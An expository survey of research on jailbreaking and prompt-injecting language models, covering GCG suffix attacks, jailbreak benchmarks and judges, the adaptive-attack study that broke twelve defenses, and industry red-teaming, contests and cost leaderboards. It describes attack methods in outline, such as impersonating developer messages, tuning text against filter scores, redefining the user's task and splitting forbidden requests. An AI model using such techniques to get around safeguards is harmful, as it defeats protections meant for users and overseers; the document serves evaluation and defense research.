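Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, had learned from ChatGPT's responses. This fits the earlier finding, from work on images, that models share weaknesses when they learn similar things. Running the search longer sometimes made a suffix transfer less well, probably because it fit the open models too closely.

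A person could still easily improve on the program. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

### Why gradients help less with text

GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, for a total of 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens. By comparison, the standard PGD attack on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network took 20 steps.

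PGD can adjust all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in one step, because the effects of small changes roughly add up. The effects of replacing several tokens don't add up this way, so GCG replaces one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token out of 20. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these down, but it has to run the model to find out whether a replacement helps.

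In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared GCG with an attack that starts from a human-written prompt and makes random changes to part of it. On Llama 2, GCG had full access to the model's gradients and used all 256,000 of its queries per request, but succeeded only 3% of the time. The other attack succeeded 90% of the time and needed 25 queries on average, not counting those its designers used to prepare it.

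### Simple defenses under the image field's rules

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), mostly at the University of Maryland, tried three familiar kinds of defense against GCG. Following the image researchers, they also considered attackers who know the defense.

The first defense was a filter that measures how improbable a text is (its perplexity). It caught nearly all of GCG's suffixes, which usually look like gibberish. The researchers then changed the attack to look for suffixes that were also probable, but it was less effective when it did. Even when the attack favored probable text as much as it could while remaining effective, only 20% of its prompts passed a filter that checked ten tokens at a time. Shortening the suffix raised this to 32%. The filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts.

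The second defense had another model paraphrase each prompt. On Vicuna, this reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix, but made answers to ordinary prompts about 10% worse. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could probably bypass the defense, since the researchers found an input that made one such model repeat an adversarial string exactly.

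The third defense was adversarial training. Generating new attacks during training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used harmful requests written by people. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Researchers would expect an adaptive attack on images to defeat a filter this simple. Jain and colleagues couldn't tell whether such defenses work better on text or the text attacks were weaker. Later results suggest the attacks were weaker. When Chao and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Llama 2, prompts from the random-search attack still succeeded 73% of the time, even though nobody had adapted them to the filter.

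Jain and colleagues also proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input. They estimated that attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so a defense that requires even more could be useful. Athalye and colleagues had rejected such limits in 2018, and *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. Requiring more computation may deter some attackers for now, but only as long as nobody finds a more efficient way to search for attacks.

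### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Three groups ran GCG on the same small version of Llama 2, building a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 56%, HarmBench reported 32% and JailbreakBench reported 3%. Chao and colleagues think the JailbreakBench figure is lower than the earlier ones mainly because they used harder requests and a stricter judge.

HarmBench was an attempt to make attack success rates comparable. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different test procedures in ten papers on automated red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. When a test only checked responses for certain phrases, changing the length of the responses could alter the success rate by up to 30%.

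HarmBench fixes the length of responses at 512 tokens and supplies 510 harmful tasks, along with a language model trained to judge them. An attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do the task, even if it makes mistakes such as errors in code, so that incompetent models don't look safe. HarmBench compared 18 attacks on 33 models. No attack worked well on all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

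The researchers also made adversarial training with GCG practical by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them throughout training, instead of creating new ones for each batch. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, much as PGD training gives limited protection outside the norm it uses.

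JailbreakBench came from a team that included five of RobustBench's creators, and its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code. It has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and flags any model that refuses more than 90% of the harmless ones. Unlike RobustBench, it has no fixed set of attacks, because the right attack depends on the defense. Researchers submit the prompts their attacks produced, and the benchmark publishes them for others to check.

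### Fixed prompts and automated judges

Published prompts make results reproducible, but a model can resist all of them and still be easy to attack. One popular handwritten prompt worked for 90% of the harmful requests on Vicuna and for none on GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was well known. The random-search attack succeeded 78% of the time on the same version of GPT-4, so anyone who had tested only the popular prompt would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was. Similarly, when researchers test a defense by reusing prompts that worked on an undefended model, the results give only a lower limit on what an attacker who adapts could achieve.

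Automated judges add their own errors. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model 90.7%. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

The best judge also labeled 11.6% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks and missed 5.5% of the real jailbreaks. At those error rates, a defense that lets through 2% of attacks would appear to let through about 13%. The overestimate is probably smaller in practice, because a third of the examples were harmless but chosen to resemble harmful ones, and a plain refusal is easier to recognize.

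An attack that uses the judge to guide its search may learn to fool the judge instead of the model. JailbreakBench therefore forbids submissions from using its judge, and HarmBench provides a separate one for development and holds back 410 of its tasks for the final test. Defenses can also exploit a judge. Rando and colleagues describe how a defense with an output filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, since the filter blocks most outputs the judge would count as jailbreaks, and the judge overlooks the harmful ones that get through.

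Standardization has not settled these problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still warns that the effects of evaluation choices can be hard to tell apart from real differences in robustness.

### A less clearly defined problem

Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Anthropic, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that researchers couldn't solve adversarial examples in image classifiers and now study jailbreaks, which they can't define precisely. For example, it isn't clear whether a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has found a jailbreak. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers.

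Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some commercial models became resistant to GCG's suffixes soon after Zou and colleagues published them. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether the models themselves improved or the companies added a filter.

Jailbreak benchmarks also conflate robustness with a developer's choices about what to allow. HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to refuse this. Those models may reproduce it without any attack, so their scores are weak evidence of whether an attacker can change their behavior.

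Both groups want some researchers to return to narrower problems. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security threat or trying to advance scientific understanding. Work on real threats can be valuable even without an exact definition of harm. Work meant to advance understanding should use a formal problem that lets researchers measure progress, as small pixel changes did.

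Schwinn and colleagues suggest some problems of this kind. One is to get a model to use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack can extract the key. The researchers would know that a solution exists, so a failure would show that the attack was weak, as it did in the brute-force test of 2023. Schwinn and colleagues also call for more work on open models, shared leaderboards, and access to commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

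These proposals are open to the objection Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018, that a convenient problem can distract researchers from the real one. Schwinn and colleagues accept this risk, noting that people had found simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed and that got past most leading models. They therefore want narrow problems to complement realistic tests, not replace them.

The claim in the title of Rando and colleagues' paper is stronger than their argument. They allow that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but say that resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved. Part of their evidence is that people still found better attacks than programs did, though the agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* suggest that this may be changing.

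Defenders of language models can also filter outputs, an option image researchers lacked because a wrong label such as "cat" looks the same as a correct one. A filter can block a chatbot's response if it contains instructions for a weapon. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong test results for such filters. An attacker then has to get past both the model and the filter, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into questions that each seem harmless.

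## Testing language model defenses against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini, Chawin Sitawarin, Sander Schulhoff, Tramèr and nine colleagues tested twelve language model defenses with attacks adapted to each one, as Carlini and Tramèr had earlier done with image defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

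Three of the twelve defenses change the model's prompt, three retrain the model on attacks, four add a separate filter, and two rely on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. The researchers, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, tested two of the defenses against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two kinds of black-box access, in which the attacker sees either the probabilities of possible outputs or only the text. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, in keeping with the earlier advice on image defenses.

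All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses those to propose better ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack was GCG. They used it on only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model got five tries at fooling the defended system and saw the response and a score after each. Training then adjusted the attacking model toward whatever had scored well.
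- In the search attack, one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

### Results

They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated email, files, chat and travel bookings. The benchmark includes static attacks, whose text stays the same whatever the defense. The table compares one of these with the search attack on 80 cases. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the GPT-5 Mini column and for MetaSecAlign, which uses its own retrained version of Llama 3.3.

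| Defense | Type | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | not applicable | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
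| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other four defenses did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning broke RPO, a prompting defense, 98% of the time, and GCG broke it 96% of the time. Two training defenses, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case. Data Sentinel relies on a secret, but the attacker still got the model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

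Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% is for Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model its designers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test would have shown that Spotlighting did little there. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even without a defense, so a static test on that model would have given a perfect score to a defense that did nothing.

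GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the paper's conclusion. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate against it from 75% to 47%. The researchers believed that more parallel attempts would raise the rate, but did not report trying this.

### Why each type of defense failed

Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are meant to keep the model on the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step that the task required, so concentrating harder on the task gave the model no more reason to refuse. RPO's designers optimized a protective prompt against a set of known attacks, but new attacks got past it.

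The training defenses failed much as image networks trained on FGSM had. Models trained to resist particular kinds of attack did not learn to resist others. The reinforcement learning attacker usually succeeded by imitating messages from the system's developer. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps generating new attacks against the model while the model learns, as the MIT group's PGD training did.

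A filter has to classify text with little information about its context. An instruction to send an email may be legitimate in one setting and an attack in another, so blocking all such instructions would also block a lot of ordinary work. The Protect AI and PIGuard filters reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and most attacks still got through. The search attack used the filters' confidence scores to find text that fooled both the filter and the model, much as Carlini and Wagner had fooled image classifiers and their detectors together.

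Data Sentinel gives a second model the untrusted text and tells it to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the word, the defense treats the text as an injection. The attacker got around this by redefining the user's task, which changed the answer while the second model still repeated the secret word.

The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 even without information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker used details from the MELON paper to aim for such injections, the success rate rose to 95%.

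### People and programs as attackers

Contestants could watch the agent's actions and retry as often as they liked, but they didn't know which defense they faced, if any. The contest and the search attack had 29 cases in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison overstates the human advantage because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of a search program. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the program.

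The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of entries succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much weaker. The contestants who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled or have learned from earlier attempts.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. On cases from a 2025 prompt injection contest, this model found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. AI agents can also devise new attack algorithms, and *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defense.

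### Was testing really worse than a decade earlier?

Nasr and colleagues call the adaptive testing of language model defenses "strictly *worse*" than the testing of image defenses ten years earlier. They say this is because some designers test only against a fixed set of old malicious prompts, while others run general attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defense.

The criticism of fixed prompts is fair, because they were successful attacks on earlier models and the designers of a new defense may have trained on them. Even a weak image attack such as FGSM computed a new change to the image for the model under test.

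The comparison is less convincing for general attacks. In 2015 the designers of defensive distillation also relied on one existing attack, and as late as 2017 hardly any image defenses had faced adaptive attacks. Some designers of language model defenses, including Jain and colleagues in 2023 and the designers of Data Sentinel, had at least tried to adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues base their claim on eight example papers for fixed prompts and three for general attacks, not on a survey of the field.

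Language model defenses are also harder to test because no attack on them is as reliable as PGD and needs as little computation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to prompt injection and then replaced its gradient with random choices. On a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. GCG's failure against a defense is therefore very weak evidence that the defense works.

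### Later tests of models and defenses

In *PISmith* (2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues at Penn State repeated the main finding with a different attack, using an attacking model trained on only 100 examples. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, two static attacks succeeded 4% and 7% of the time on average. The trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time on a single try and almost always within ten tries. They also tested seven other defenses. The ones that let the model work normally were easy to break, while more resistant defenses made it much worse at ordinary tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign stopped nearly all template attacks, but that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning still found attacks that worked.

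Results on stronger models are more mixed. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues tried succeeded 45% of the time on the small open model but only 4.7% of the time on GPT-5, which often asked the user for clarification instead of acting. With four separate attempts, the attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. These figures probably understate GPT-5's vulnerability because the search for attacks was fairly short.

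A longer search did better against newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested seven models on 100 cases. Their attack used 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per case. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of cases after 150 attempts and in 66% after all 320. None of the other models resisted in more than 10% of cases.

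These figures may overstate the danger. Kurakin and colleagues had the agents aim for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which gave a model fewer signs of an attack than an attempt to steal data would have. They argue that an attacker could combine several harmless actions to cause harm. They also switched off the separate protections that Google normally runs alongside Gemini, so they tested the models and not the complete products.

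### Defenses outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising kind of defense, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan the agent has already made, so their attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the cases they selected. Such an agent is less useful, because it can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. But because the study left these defenses out, it can't show that every defense fails.

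The case for putting security outside the model draws on older software. Attackers used to hide database commands in the text they typed into web forms. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, not by getting better at recognizing malicious text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can't separate instructions from data so cleanly, so ordinary software should decide which actions the agent may take, even if malicious text has misled the model. One such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its designers reported no successful injections within their threat model.

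Designers have mostly tested these systems with static attacks too. Narisetty and colleagues, at the company LaunchSafe, tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. With a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The lower success rate of adaptive attacks compared with static ones is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker can always reuse the static attacks, so the lower rate suggests a poor attack or random variation. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template and acknowledge that a stronger attack might do better.

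In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking AI systems, tested six defenses. They gave a model three secrets and had another model try to extract them. Five defenses relied on the model to protect itself, and these failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. The sixth, a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the model's instructions, leaked nothing in thousands of attacks.

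The scoring made this result almost inevitable. The researchers counted a secret as leaked only if its exact text appeared in the response, and the filter blocks that text. A response that spelled the secret backwards would have passed the filter and been counted as safe.

### Objections to the standard

Companies can limit queries, suspend accounts and watch for suspicious behavior. A test that gives the attacker unlimited resources leaves out these measures and may make a layered system look weaker than it is.

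Many of the attacks needed few queries, though. When the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the median number of queries was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. If a company had a 5% chance of noticing each query, an attacker would get through 14 queries unnoticed about 49% of the time, and through 46 about 9% of the time. A defense that merely slows the attacker down can therefore be valuable if something else can detect the attack. But this works only if the attacker has to practice on the real target, and anyone can download PIGuard and practice on a private copy.

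The study of secrets gives some support for layering defenses. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret. Each of these defenses had leaked secrets in fewer than 3,000 attacks when used alone. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of filters, and they argue that adding more does not solve the underlying problem. They accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers and are worth having. Their standard applies to claims that a defense is robust. A designer who claims only that a defense makes attacks harder can report the increase in difficulty.

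Another objection is that success rates depend on the judge. One of Nasr and colleagues' own attackers learned to get high scores against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence that the defense had failed. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attacks on agents are easier to judge than attacks on chatbots, because a program can check whether the agent took an action, such as sending an email. Hofer and colleagues used such checks for their final results and used a language model judge only to guide the search. When that judge predicted success on the small open model, it was wrong almost half the time. Its mistakes probably made the attack weaker, but they couldn't inflate the reported success rate.

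### How to judge a defense paper

A reader can put these questions to a paper in order. A bad answer to an early one usually makes the later numbers uninformative.

1. What may the attacker do, and what counts as success? A good paper says which text the attacker controls, what the attacker knows, how many queries are allowed and which outcome the defense should prevent. Wallace and colleagues, for example, let the attacker change one tool result or a few unimportant files, with a limited number of queries.
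2. Were the attacks adaptive? Old prompts and an unmodified copy of GCG don't count.
3. Does the same attack break the model without the defense? It should nearly always succeed. If it fails on both versions, the test says nothing about the defense.
4. How capable was the attacker? Three weaker Gemini models found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon itself succeeded in 13% of cases. The attacking model should be at least as strong as the one it attacks, and skilled people should try as well.
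5. Did the attack converge? The paper should plot success against the number of queries over several independent runs. Even a curve that levels off can mislead, because the attacks that Deep and colleagues ran often made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly.
6. How did the researchers decide that an attack had worked? The best evidence is a check on what the agent did. If a model does the judging, people should review a sample of its decisions, and the defense shouldn't use the same test as the judge.
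7. How much worse does the defense make the same model at ordinary tasks, and how often does it block harmless requests?
8. Can other people attack it? Besides releasing their code, designers should offer an easy way to send the defended system new inputs. Attackers should share their tools too, where that is safe. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive prompt injection attack that they could reproduce from public code, and it broke just 2 of 80 cases on a Gemini model with its normal protections. Their own attack broke 6 using at most 25 queries per case.

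## What AI companies and outside testers took from the university work

AI companies now routinely red-team their models before release, using both people and programs as attackers. This practice has roots in the university work and elsewhere. Several university researchers who attacked image classifiers later joined these companies or founded firms that test models for them. Some companies also follow the researchers' rules for judging a defense, though unevenly.

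### Careers

Carlini finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, went to Google, and later moved to Anthropic. Mądry went from MIT to OpenAI in 2023 and led its new Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models, with Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, who had worked with him on the GCG suffix attack.

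Adam Gleave, who helped write the study of attacks on KataGo, co-founded FAR.AI. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and until recently doubted that anyone could build effective defenses against AI misuse.

Some of the continuity comes from people in industry. Alexey Kurakin was already at Google when he tried multi-step attacks on images in 2016, and ten years later he led Google DeepMind's tests with swarms of AI agents. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", later co-founded OpenAI.

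These careers show that people who knew the academic rules were in a position to apply them, but not that their employers did. For example, OpenAI moved Mądry from Preparedness to research on reasoning in 2024, so it is hard to judge from his job titles how much he influenced the way the company tests its models.

### Citations

Citations give more direct evidence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a safeguard against users who want help with cyberattacks. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues cite the twelve-defense study by Nasr, Carlini and others both as a reason not to rely on training a model to refuse and when they concede that their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google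 deployed probes because they can still catch less determined attackers.

The 28 references in FAR.AI's report on its model leaderboard include the GCG paper and other work on language models, but nothing on attacking image classifiers. A Toronto group that measures the cost of jailbreaks takes its central idea from cryptography textbooks of the 1990s. So testers seem to have learned the academic rules mainly from recent papers on language models, several of which Carlini, Kolter or Tramèr helped write. Three papers are too few to show how common this is.

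### Older forms of red-teaming

The term "red team" comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which one team played the Soviet side. Computer security adopted a similar practice. In the early 1970s, a US Air Force team broke into Multics, an operating system that many users shared, to test whether it was safe for military use. Wagner's group at Berkeley also came from computer security, so the image researchers and the companies got some of the same habits from that field.

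Two company projects from 2022 had more influence on the early red-teaming of chatbots than any image attack. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, and a classifier to detect offensive replies. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to train the questioning model to provoke more of these replies. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic instead paid people to talk to models and try to get harmful answers. They collected nearly 39,000 attempts and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger.

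Neither project needed gradients or a perturbation budget. Their main purpose was to discover what kinds of harm a model might do, whereas Carlini and Wagner were testing specific claims that a defense worked. Google (2025) still draws a similar distinction between red-teaming that simulates real attacks and red-teaming that looks for problems in the content a model produces. Perez's trained attacker is at least as close an ancestor of today's automated red-teaming as PGD is. The university work contributed more to the standard for deciding when a failed attack is evidence of robustness than to the idea of attacking one's own model.

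### How companies test their models

That standard starts with a threat model. In a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its threat modeling for weapons looks for situations in which the model could help someone cause severe harm. It bases these situations on published literature, case studies and expert opinion, and calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. This kind of threat model identifies which outcomes matter but does not specify what the attacker knows or is allowed to do.

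Testers also have to specify which system they are attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards and notes which version each test used. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also acknowledges that the safeguards block some harmless requests. Disclosing this is the language model equivalent of reporting clean accuracy.

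Image researchers wanted precise claims to avoid disputes over what counts as a successful attack, but such disputes still happen. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

The companies' use of adaptive attackers most clearly shows the influence of the academic standard. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their protections, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. These steps follow the 2019 checklist's advice to assume that the attacker knows the defense and to attack its parts as well as the whole.

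OpenAI combines old and new attacks in its own tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, which are useful mainly for catching old faults that have returned, and then ran its latest automated attackers. One of Anthropic's system cards has sections on adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections.

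Other published results rely on fixed prompts or leave out red-teaming. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal set of single-message jailbreak templates used to measure the underlying model's robustness, although xAI also let outside testers attack an early version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives content safety results from automated evaluations and notes that they do not come from human evaluation or red-teaming.

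Companies often report the share of attacks that succeed or fail, though the effort an attacker needs would be more informative. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has safeguards beyond refusals, so the calculation shows only why the number of tries matters. Kramár and colleagues report the defender's costs, finding that their best probes perform about as well as a language model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

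### Government institutes and public contests

The UK institute measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute had found jailbreaks for every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies attributed the increase to engineering work on safeguards, and noted that more capable models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak.

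The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked with Gray Swan on a large red-teaming competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests as a way to test systems against many people inventing new attacks.

Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company would release new scenarios every week until November 2. Contestants work in simulated environments and attack models with their safeguards on. They can use AI agents only under human supervision. Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards.

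Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first contest, in 2024, had broken some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but usually failed within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. A model may survive longer because it is more robust or because fewer skilled attackers tried to break it.

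Contests like this are less independent than they may look. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan says it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sponsors have reason to want real weaknesses found before criminals do, but they also have some influence over what outsiders may test and publish.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it costs to break their safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

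They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, such as role-play, encoded text and false claims of authority. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, the researchers tested each attack in up to three rounds, separately for each model and type of threat:

1. They tried the attack on 8 requests and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half.
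2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same cutoff.
3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests for that type of threat. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
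| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models and none on the two stronger ones. On Grok, one of the weaker models, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for at least one type of threat, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks.

FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This overstates the result, because neither the random attacks nor the expert's attacks included a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

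Automated judges decided whether each attack had worked. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 600 responses. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than they counted. The researchers did not check whether the harmful instructions were accurate.

Timm and colleagues left out all attacks that adjust to the model's responses, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore falls short of the standard in the twelve-defense study. The successful attacks on Grok and Gemini still prove weaknesses, however simple the attacks were, but the omission makes the results for Claude and GPT much weaker evidence of security. In earlier FAR.AI research that Gleave co-wrote, conventional attacks never got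 past a layered defense, while an attack that defeated one layer at a time succeeded 71% of the time.

FAR.AI acknowledges this limit and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." It says developers can meet this minimum standard with defenses other companies already use. Timm and colleagues credit the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This explanation is plausible because Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all the attacks.

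### What a cost figure means

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages, the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

In this calculation, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 of 103 requests, then tries those that do well on the other 95 to confirm that they are reliable. Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, a fifth of the candidates pass the first check, and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per candidate and tries about 50 candidates, for a total of $67.50. If many of the successful attacks are variants of one idea, the correction raises the estimate, because the attacker has fewer distinct attacks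 to find.

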